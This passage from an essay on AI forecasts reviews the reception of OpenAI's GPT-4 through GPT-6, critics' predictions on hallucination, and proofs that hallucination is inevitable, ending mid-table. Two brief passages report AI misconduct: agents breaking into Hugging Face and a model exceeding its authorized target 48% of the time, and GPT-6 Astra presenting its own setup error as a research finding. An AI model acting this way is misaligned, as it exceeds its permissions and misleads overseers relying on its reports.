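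The clearest evidence came from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". It also published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers, followed in November.

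No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them. They are very hard to reconcile with the view that language models only do well on problems similar to ones they have seen. Marcus could still reply that he was criticizing only "pure scaling", meaning bigger models trained on more text, and that the later systems also relied on reinforcement learning and on tools such as proof checkers. That narrower claim may be right. But he had also written that GPT-5 showed "exactly what it means to hit a wall", and developers got past any such wall in little more than a year.

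He was right about some of what he wrote that week. He doubted that GPT-5 would lead for more than a couple of months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on AA-Omniscience in November 2025. He also complained that "hallucinations linger", and in the same month as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the two highest-ranked models still invented answers to more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions they didn't get right. Lean can reject a false step in a proof before anyone relies on it, but no such program exists for most of the facts people ask chatbots about.

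## GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 compared with GPT-5

Not all of OpenAI's recent flagship models fell short of expectations as GPT-5 did. GPT-4 surprised people who had expected less of it, and most early testers of GPT-6 were impressed despite OpenAI's very bold publicity. GPT-4.5 also disappointed people, even though Altman had warned that it would not do well on benchmarks.

### GPT-4 and the 100 trillion parameters

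The most extravagant expectation for GPT-4 was that it would have about 100 trillion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, gave Wired that figure in 2021 and said the model would not be ready for several years. He said he had learned both from talking to OpenAI. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so GPT-4 would have been about 570 times as large.

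The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4* is by a writer who helped spread the claim in an article that also shortened Feldman's "several years" to a "few years". Altman denied the figure at an online meetup soon afterwards but asked the audience not to publish his remarks. The writer waited until April 2022 to publish a correction.

The rumour returned after ChatGPT's success. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reprints a January 2023 post that compared 175 billion parameters with 100 trillion and promised "something absolutely mindblowing". The article notes that size is a poor guide to ability because smaller models trained on more data can also perform well.

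Altman called the figure of 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 "complete bullshit" in an interview that month, and said people were "begging to be disappointed" and would be. Futurism wondered whether he was deliberately lowering expectations. OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count (AIwire, 2023), so outsiders could not check the figure, but Altman's repeated denials make it very unlikely.

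Some well-informed people had underestimated GPT-4's abilities. In 2022 Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam, and thought this would take two or three years. A week after GPT-4's release, he wrote that OpenAI had done it in a few months, and that the model had answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Many prominent people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months, which they probably would not have done if GPT-4 had disappointed them.

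The order of OpenAI's releases made the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 look more sudden. According to the timeline in *GPT-6* (Thompson, 2026), OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. It released GPT-4 less than four months after that launch. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%.

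A year after its release, GPT-4 was still a strong model but no longer clearly the best. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena in March 2024. That spring Altman called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again", a remark quoted in *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"*. He was promoting future models, so this doesn't show that he thought GPT-4 had been a disappointment in 2023.

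### GPT-4.5, the giant that few people used

According to Fortune (2023), Altman told an audience at MIT a month after GPT-4's release that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Less than two years later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time.

Reports of trouble with GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, appeared well before its release. The Information reported in November 2024 that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some OpenAI employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, and that Google and Anthropic had similar problems. Both articles described diminishing returns, with each increase in training costing more and bringing less improvement, partly because developers were running short of good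 new text. Altman replied on X, "there is no wall".

Sam Altman was much more restrained when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. He wrote that it was the first model that felt to him "like talking to a thoughtful person", but he also called it "a giant, expensive model" and said it "won't crush benchmarks". Developers had to pay $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

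Many users found GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 hard to see. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, liked GPT-4.5 and ran a blind poll on X comparing its answers with GPT-4's. His followers preferred GPT-4's answers on four of the five prompts. Such a small poll is weak evidence of quality, but it shows that people could miss the difference. GPT-4.5's better knowledge of facts, which was clear on SimpleQA, would not help much with a request for a joke or a poem.

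In April, less than seven weeks after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 in July. After GPT-5 came out, only ChatGPT's highest-paying subscribers could still use GPT-4.5. By the first anniversary of GPT-4.5's launch, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex.

The press reports were therefore right about Orion, and a larger model was no longer enough for a successful flagship. But they were a poor guide to AI progress as a whole, because developers had found another way to improve models. OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after the reports appeared, and its improvement came mainly from reasoning training.

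### Forecasts for GPT-6

In June 2024, Suleyman gave the best-known forecast about GPT-6-scale models on a podcast with the investor Seth Rosenberg. He said models still had difficulty following instructions "with subtlety and nuance" over long periods, Digital Trends reports. Doing so consistently in unfamiliar settings, he said, would take 100 times as much computing power in training, or "not GPT-5 but more like GPT-6-scale models". He thought it would be "about two years before we have systems that can really take action".

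"GPT-6-scale" describes an amount of computing power. Suleyman had said in 2023 that each generation used about ten times as much computing power as the one before, so 100 times as much meant two generations after GPT-4. He worked at Microsoft and was not forecasting what OpenAI would put in a product called GPT-6, but a post on X that spread the clip summarized this as a forecast about "GPT-6 in 2 years time".

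The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed* explains Suleyman's reasoning. To act in other software, a model has to output a command in exactly the right form. He put current accuracy at 80% and said that users would need 99% before they trusted such a system. If a task takes ten commands and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the model will complete the task about 11% of the time, compared with about 90% if each has a 99% chance.

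Until then, Suleyman recommended using the models in areas that could tolerate some inaccuracy, and gave legal research as an example. The example was unfortunate, because Magesh and colleagues were publishing their results on hallucination in legal products at about the same time.

Thompson collects several of Altman's forecasts. In February 2025, Altman told an audience in Tokyo that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would be like "discovering new science". Twelve days after GPT-5's launch, he said that GPT-6 would arrive after a shorter wait and adapt to each user, but that models had "already saturated the chat use case". In March 2026, he said he hoped the model OpenAI was training in Texas would be the best in the world, "hopefully by a lot".

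### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, so Altman was right about the shorter wait. The company made grand claims for the model at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

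Altman's forecast about science came true for GPT-6. For over a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result on large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

People outside OpenAI were also impressed. Engineers at Latent Space, who had early access, judged Astra fully capable of an AI engineer's work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, calls the model a "step-function change". ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. With that software, it also needed fewer moves than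 the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings that most real problems lack.

Whether Astra was the best model "by a lot" depended on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it came first on a combined index from the research group Epoch AI, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, three Claude models beat it, and its score of 61.2 was barely above the 60.9 of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

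GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's ranking. Artificial Analysis had revised the ranking between the two releases, so the two models' gains are not exactly comparable, but the minor release clearly gained more than the flagship had. It did not improve on Artificial Analysis's coding ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed it first on their test of 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

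Suleyman's forecast was fairly accurate on timing. By September 2026 OpenAI could show Astra laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return in ordinary software. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which showed that they could take complicated actions without staying within their instructions. In a test that OpenAI based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

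Systems had not reached the 99% reliability that Suleyman thought users would need. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Both contain harder tasks than most people would give an assistant, so Astra probably succeeded more often on everyday errands. Suleyman was right that systems would soon take action, but too optimistic if he meant that people could leave them unsupervised.

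### Work that the newest models still get wrong

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI gave models tasks that the organization's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and each met 65% of the criteria on average. Someone still had to find and correct the faults in every task, so staff could not hand over 65% of the work.

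The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer given the same assignment made a simple chart.

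Epoch's average is low partly because the group removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Staff now partly automate chart-making. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered those two models and four others, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

Astra had all the evidence it needed but misread it, so its false finding was not the usual kind of invented fact. It would still mislead a colleague who read only the conclusion. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Fable 5.2 built him a website about a 1941 poetry course, and he found no major errors in it, but the first version was so dull that he called it "a brutal slog". The model had looked up its sources and used other AI agents to check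 the facts. Models that answer from memory still invent facts. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, gave false answers to more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right. Mollick's description therefore fits models with time and tools better than models without them.

### Four flagships side by side

| Flagship | Months since the last flagship | Notable OpenAI releases in between | OpenAI's publicity | Reception at launch | A year later |
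|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 34 | GPT-3.5, ChatGPT | Restrained | Impressed many experts | Strong, but overtaken |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 23 | GPT-4o, o1 | Restrained | Improvement hard to see | Withdrawn for developers |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 (29 since GPT-4) | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 | Bold | Good but unsurprising | Progress had continued |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | 13 | Six, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Bold | Impressed most early testers | Too early to judge |

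Four cases can show a pattern at most, and several things varied at once. GPT-4 came after the longest wait and had one of the best receptions, but GPT-6 impressed people after only 13 months. Interim releases probably made GPT-5 look like a smaller step, yet GPT-6 had more of them. OpenAI made restrained claims about GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and bold ones about GPT-5 and GPT-6. Each pair contains one success and one disappointment, so publicity alone can't explain the difference in reception.

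GPT-4 scored well on a bar exam and GPT-6 improved a famous result about prime numbers, both striking achievements that earlier public models could not match. The main gains in GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were broader knowledge and fewer errors, which are valuable but hard to notice in a day's use. If that is why those two models disappointed people, a flagship model that greatly reduced hallucination but offered little else new would probably disappoint them too.

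## Forecasts that hallucination would stay

Three well-known critics of language models, Emily Bender, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, forecast that hallucination would not go away. They were right as of 2025, when Altman and Suleyman had expected it to have faded. Marcus and LeCun also doubted that language models would learn to reason reliably, but many of the errors they had in mind have since disappeared. In 2024 three computer scientists published a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some questions, though the proof has little bearing on how often models hallucinate in practice.

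### Bender: "This isn't fixable"

The article that reported Altman's answer in New Delhi also quoted Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. She told O'Brien, "This isn't fixable," and blamed a mismatch between the technology and the uses people proposed for it.

As Bender described it, a language model estimates how likely different strings of words are. That is enough for a spell checker, or for transcription software choosing the most natural wording, because a person or a recording supplies the content. A chatbot has to supply the content itself, and Bender said that models used this way "are designed to make things up. That's all they do", and that if the result happens to be true, "that is by chance".

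She added that even if developers made models more accurate, the remaining errors would probably be on obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. This prediction has held up well. The newest models rarely invent references, but the models in the *HalluHard* test still cited real sources for claims those sources don't contain. Models also still hallucinate on niche subjects, even though many cruder faults have disappeared.

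The phrase "by chance" has held up less well. Random guessing would get hardly any of AA-Omniscience's specialist questions right, and Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79%. Bender may have meant only that models are not trained to be truthful, which is a fair description of pre-training. But developers can reward correct answers and abstention afterwards. Models also contain some information about their own reliability, since the answers they repeat most consistently are the most likely to be right.

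Bender's main forecast has no date, so a model that never hallucinated would refute it, but nothing could confirm it. In the same article, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, made the milder point that a model that predicts the next word will do so inaccurately at "some rate". Altman could have agreed with that. The important question was how low the rate could go, and Bender gave no figure. Her argument also applies less to a chatbot with web search, because the documents it finds supply much of the content, as a recording does for transcription software.

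### Marcus: similar predictions for each new model

Marcus's forecasts are easier to score because he tied many of them to named models and years. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, he guaranteed that GPT-4 would impress people, then made seven "dark predictions" about it. He wrote that fluent hallucinations would still be common and that the model would make stupid errors that were hard to anticipate. He expected it to solve many of the problems in older tests but still reason unreliably, particularly in longer, more complex scenarios. He also thought developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software.

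These predictions were largely right about GPT-4. It hallucinated more often than the legal research tools on the same questions, and it made the elementary errors that reasoning models later fixed. When GPT-4 launched, Marcus wrote in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* that it was "amazing" but also "a failure" because it had not solved truthfulness or reliability. In June 2024, Suleyman still put the accuracy of models' commands to other software at only 80%.

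Shortly before GPT-5's release, Marcus made seven predictions "that might sound familiar" in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. One was that the model would still make "shake-your-head stupid errors". Users caught it miscounting letters within hours of the launch.

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would "continue to haunt generative AI" that year. Both did, but "haunt" is so vague that the forecast would have come true even if the error rate had fallen by 90%.

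He also made a riskier forecast, with low confidence, that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025. He defined that as a huge leap across the board "as judged by community consensus". OpenAI did release a model called GPT-5, but most reviewers found it good but unsurprising. He was right by his own definition, although METR's tests suggested that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as big as the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

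Marcus judged his core predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", including the one that hallucination would have no robust solution. He admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, and it did so at a valuation of over $150 billion. He added that o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released, might be an exception. Reasoning models like o3 later removed many of the errors he had listed.

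Marcus wrote that AI would "presumably solve" all these errors "someday", but he expected trustworthy AI to need new architectures with explicit knowledge and models of the world at their core. That looks wrong for reasoning, because Queen and Zou's retest found that miscounted letters and failed sums in unfamiliar number bases were no longer problems by September 2026, and the models that overcame them were still language models. Marcus deserves some credit for also predicting that within a decade the field would move from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques. Web search and proof checkers are examples of such techniques.

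Marcus had argued about this with the blogger Scott Alexander before ChatGPT existed. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander pointed out that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later models, and he expected new flaws to disappear too. Marcus replied that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right, but that the underlying problem remained.

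New problems of the same kind can help settle such a dispute. Sums in bases other than ten are a good test because the supply is unlimited, and newer models can do them, which favors Alexander. New questions about obscure facts favor Marcus, because most leading models still invent some of the answers.

### LeCun: errors that multiply

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a mathematical reason for pessimism. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

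(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Auto-regressive models write one token after another, each based on the text so far. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has a 0.7% chance. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun's conclusion that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He expected factual and controllable systems to arrive eventually, but they "just won't be auto-regressive LLMs", he wrote in a post quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs*.

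*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from them. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* also objects to the second assumption, arguing that a model that reasons in steps can write down a wrong answer and then correct it.

The result is very different if a model can recover from its errors. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 10% chance per token of getting back on track. In a long answer, it will be on track about 91% of the time (10 ÷ 11), however long the answer is. Without recovery, its chance of still being right after 1,000 tokens would be about 0.004%.

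The errors are also unevenly spread. Most tokens in an answer carry almost no risk of error, but a few, such as the date of an unfamiliar person's birthday, carry a great deal. If a reasoning model wrote 20,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem and was right 90% of the time, *e* in LeCun's formula would be about one in 190,000. At that rate, the model would get a ten-token factual answer wrong only about once in 19,000 attempts. But Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

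Reasoning errors declined sooner than invented facts, partly because a model can check a sum by redoing it but needs a source to check someone's birthday.

LeCun (2023) posted in October that language models had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities", and that making them larger and training them on more data would not fix this. He can reasonably defend this claim, because GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on size and data, disappointed people, and the largest gains in reasoning came from a different kind of training. But that training did not require the redesign he had called for, since reasoning models still write one token at a time.

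### Which claims held

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender | Hallucination isn't fixable | None | Open: greatly reduced but not gone |
| Bender | The remaining errors will be harder to notice | None | Mostly right so far |
| Marcus | GPT-4 will hallucinate often and reason unreliably | GPT-4's release | Right |
| Marcus | Hallucinations will persist | End of 2025 | Right |
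| Marcus | Reasoning errors will persist | End of 2025 | Right, but many have gone since |
| Marcus | No model will be widely seen as a huge leap | End of 2025 | Right by his definition |
| Marcus | Trustworthy AI will need new architectures | None | Looks wrong for reasoning, open for facts |
| LeCun | Errors multiply, so long answers fail | None | Wrong as a general rule |
| LeCun | Size and data won't fix reasoning | None | Partly right: a new kind of training did much of it |

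All the forecasts in the table with deadlines are Marcus's, and all of them came true. But his deadlines were short, and most of the flaws that Queen and Zou studied were still noticeable after two years. Someone who forecast every January that a well-known flaw would last until December would usually have been right, even without knowing anything about language models.

### What other forecasters expected

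Many amateur forecasters were as hopeful as the developers. *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 12 June 2023, the same month Altman and Suleyman made their forecasts. The baseline was GPT-4 at its release, and the deadline was 30 June 2025. When 47 people had taken part, the community forecast was 80%. By the end, 65 people had taken part, the forecast was 10%, and the question resolved as "No".

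The community's score suggests that the optimism lasted a long time. On Metaculus's baseline scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores zero. The community scored −85.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 72% over the two years.

A companion question, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), opened on the same day. The community forecast was 16 November 2024, but the improvement came six months earlier, on 13 May 2024. Forecasters on the site were therefore too pessimistic about this smaller improvement, although they had been too optimistic about a fivefold reduction.

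Even the fivefold forecast may have been only slightly early on one measure. GPT-5 came out five weeks after the deadline, and in OpenAI's test with web search, its reasoning version gave about a fifth as many answers with factual errors as o3 did. But without search it still got around 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrong, so the forecasters were much too optimistic on that test.

On Manifold, another forecasting site, a market on whether hallucination would be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2025 stood at 5% in June 2025 and 8% that autumn. "Fixed" is a stricter standard than a fivefold reduction, so these prices don't measure how far opinion had moved since 2023. The low prices look right, since leading models still made up answers to hard questions at the end of 2025.

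Researchers were doubtful too. AAAI (2025), an international association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them mainly in academia and about a fifth students. Around 60% of those who answered disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The other 40% may include people with no opinion as well as optimists. The survey gave no date for "soon", and 59% thought trustworthiness was currently ill-defined.

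As remedies for hallucination, the respondents most wanted research into new neural network architectures, which 73% called important or very important for factuality, followed by external fact-checking tools at 70%. Since then, the clearest gains have come from search, which is similar to external fact-checking, and from training models to abstain.

Many respondents also shared Marcus's doubts about reasoning. About 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. The mathematical proofs that language models produced in 2026 make that estimate look too high, although symbolic proof checkers helped verify those proofs.

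### A proof that every model must hallucinate

The strongest claim that hallucination will stay is mathematical. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as any program that always answers a question it is given. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates in that world if it still gets at least one question wrong, however long it is trained.

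The proof uses diagonalization, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. Put all possible questions in a numbered list. This is possible because every question is a finite string of characters.
2. Put the models in a numbered list too, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
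3. Choose a "correct" answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's answer. For question 2, choose one that differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on down the list.
4. Model 1 is now wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onward, and model 500 on every question from the 500th onward. Every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The table shows the start of such a list, with numbers as answers.

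| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Model 3 gets the first two questions right and then fails on the third. Better training produces a different model, but that model is already on the list. A model also can't remove all its errors by checking its own work, because the model and its checking procedure together are another program on the list.

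The weakness is in step 3, which defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models' answers. The proof shows that for any model there is some possible world in which the model is wrong, but the real world may not be that one, because real facts, such as Canberra being Australia's capital, don't depend on what a model answers.

Xu and colleagues also list real problems that are too hard for certain kinds of model. One is to write out every string of a given length that can be made from two letters. There are more than a thousand trillion such strings of 50 letters, so no current model could finish. A person couldn't finish either, but would say so instead of inventing a list.

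They point out two further limits on their result. It does not cover errors on problems that a model has the computing ability to solve, which include questions about birthdays, book titles and most of the other facts in this history. It also does not apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, such as from a database or from web search, which the leading chatbots had by 2025.

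### Replies to the proof

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, in which every model fails against the same set of correct answers. They object to the conclusion people drew from it, because infinitely many questions can still make up a tiny share of what people ask. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but gives a wrong answer only about once in a million queries.

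They then prove that, whatever the correct answers are, a method that memorizes questions and answers can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough correct training examples. This works because very long questions are rare, and with enough examples almost every shorter question that people are likely to ask will have appeared in training.

This could take an impractical amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can be huge and do not recommend the method. They use it to show that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the limit established by the diagonal proof.

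*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that such results assume future questions will resemble the training data. Because the world changes, no finite record of the past can guarantee correct answers about the future. This is true, but it applies equally to people and encyclopedias.

Abstaining is the other way a model might avoid hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* defines even "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the correct answer. Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will still hallucinate in some possible world.

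Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that no program that always stops can correctly answer every arithmetic statement that a standard set of axioms can prove or refute, even if it may abstain on the statements the axioms leave unsettled. A program could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and would eventually find one or the other for each settled statement, but it would search forever on an unsettled one.

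The difficulty is therefore deciding when to give up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues that leads to a similar conclusion. It applies to systems that give equivalent answers to differently worded versions of a question. If such a system always answers, it will hallucinate infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. To avoid this, it must be able to output "I don't know" and have a setting that determines when it gives up.

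When a model declines to answer questions about everyday facts to avoid errors, the number of correct answers it withholds depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. In a less extreme simulation, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that a well-calibrated model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its hallucination rate from 25% to 5%. That would make many products much less useful, but it is a practical problem that better models can reduce, not a mathematical barrier.

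### What the proof means for a forecast with a date

The proof rules out a model that answers every possible question from its training alone and is never wrong. Sutskever came closest to forecasting such a model when he said he hoped to address hallucination "completely", but he was probably thinking of the questions people ask in practice.

It does not rule out a forecast that the best model will answer fewer than 5% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly by a given year, because those questions are a finite list with known answers. It also doesn't rule out Suleyman's forecast that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated", whether the threshold is 20% or 0.1%. The reply by Suzuki and colleagues doesn't support such forecasts, because a proof that enough data would work doesn't show when anyone will have that data.

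The theorem also can't explain why hallucination rates changed so much between 2023 and 2026, or why they differ so widely among models released in the same month, because it applies equally to all of them. Someone who cited it in 2024 against Suleyman's forecast would have been right that the forecast would fail, but for the wrong reason. In 2025, chatbots were still inventing quotations and naming a dead pope as the current one, and neither error was caused by the limits of computation.

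## Why these forecasts ran high when others ran low

Between 2021 and 2025, developers, critics, journalists and forecasting sites made the forecasts below. "Over" marks an overprediction and "Under" the reverse.

| Who | When | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Early 2023 | Better human feedback may fix hallucination "completely" | Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 still almost never abstained | Over |
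| Altman | June 2023 | Hallucination "much, much better" | Mid-2025 | Better on SimpleQA, no measured gain in ChatGPT's news answers | Slightly over |
| Altman | June 2023 | People will stop talking about it | Mid-2025 | Claude users' top concern in 2026 | Over |
| Suleyman | June 2023 | "Largely eliminated" | End of 2025 | GPT-5 wrong on over 40% of SimpleQA without search | Over |
| Metaculus | From June 2023 | 80% chance of a fivefold cut from GPT-4's level | June 2025 | Did not happen | Over |
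| Metaculus | From June 2023 | Significantly more factual than GPT-4 | November 2024 | Happened in May 2024 | Under |
| Hoffman, according to Marcus | 2023 | Hallucination gone | Three months later | Still common | Over |
| Crovitz | Late 2023 | Models begin to stop making things up | End of 2024 | Chatbots repeated more false claims in 2025 than in 2024 | Over |
| Legal publishers | 2023–24 | Their tools hardly ever hallucinate, or never do | Already true | Hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers | Over |
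| Habib | April 2024 | Solvable "within a year" | April 2025 | Training methods came soon after, products later | Over |
| Optimists about o1 | September 2024 | Fewer elementary errors | None | Many had gone by September 2026 | Right |
| Optimists about o1 | September 2024 | Fewer invented facts | None | More with o3, fewer later | Premature |
| Feldman | 2021 | GPT-4 will have 100 trillion parameters | GPT-4's release | Altman denied it | Almost certainly over |
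| Gates | 2022 | A model will pass a biology exam in two or three years | 2024–25 | Took a few months | Under |
| Chen | March 2023 | GPT-5 will be AGI | December 2023 | Released in August 2025, not AGI | Over |
| Murati | June 2024 | "PhD-level" at specific tasks | December 2025 | 88.4% on GPQA in August 2025 | Right |
| Suleyman | June 2024 | Systems that "can really take action" | Mid-2026 | They could act, but not reliably | Right on timing |
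| Altman | February 2025 | A leap to GPT-5 "similar" to the last one | GPT-5's release | Similar on METR's tasks, small to most users | Right on one measure |
| Altman | February 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-6 will be like "discovering new science" | None | GPT-6 Astra helped improve results on prime numbers | Right for GPT-6 |
| Polymarket | August 2025 | 75% chance that OpenAI has the best model | End of August 2025 | Google won narrowly | Over |
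| Marcus | 2022–25 | Hallucination and reasoning errors will persist | End of 2025 | Both did, but many reasoning errors have since gone | Right |
| Marcus | January 2025 | Perhaps no model widely seen as a huge leap | End of 2025 | GPT-5 seemed a small step | Right by his definition |
| Marcus | 2022 | Trustworthy AI will need new architectures | None | Language models learned to reason | Looks wrong for reasoning |
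| Bender | 2023 | Hallucination "isn't fixable" | None | Much reduced, not gone | Open |
| LeCun | 2023 | Errors multiply, so long answers fail | None | Reasoning models write long, correct answers | Under |
| LeCun | 2023 | Size and data won't fix reasoning | None | A new kind of training did much of it | Partly right |
| AAAI survey | 2025 | About 60% doubt that factuality will soon be solved | "Soon" | Not solved by late 2026 | Right so far |
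| Manifold | 2025 | 5% to 8% chance that hallucination is "fixed" | End of 2025 | Not fixed | Right |

All but one of the forecasts that gave a date for hallucination to fade were too optimistic, and the exception predicted only a significant improvement on GPT-4. Forecasts about flagship models had a more mixed record.

### Forecasts that ran low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests. Two of the tests became well known. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their forecasts with the results.

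| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
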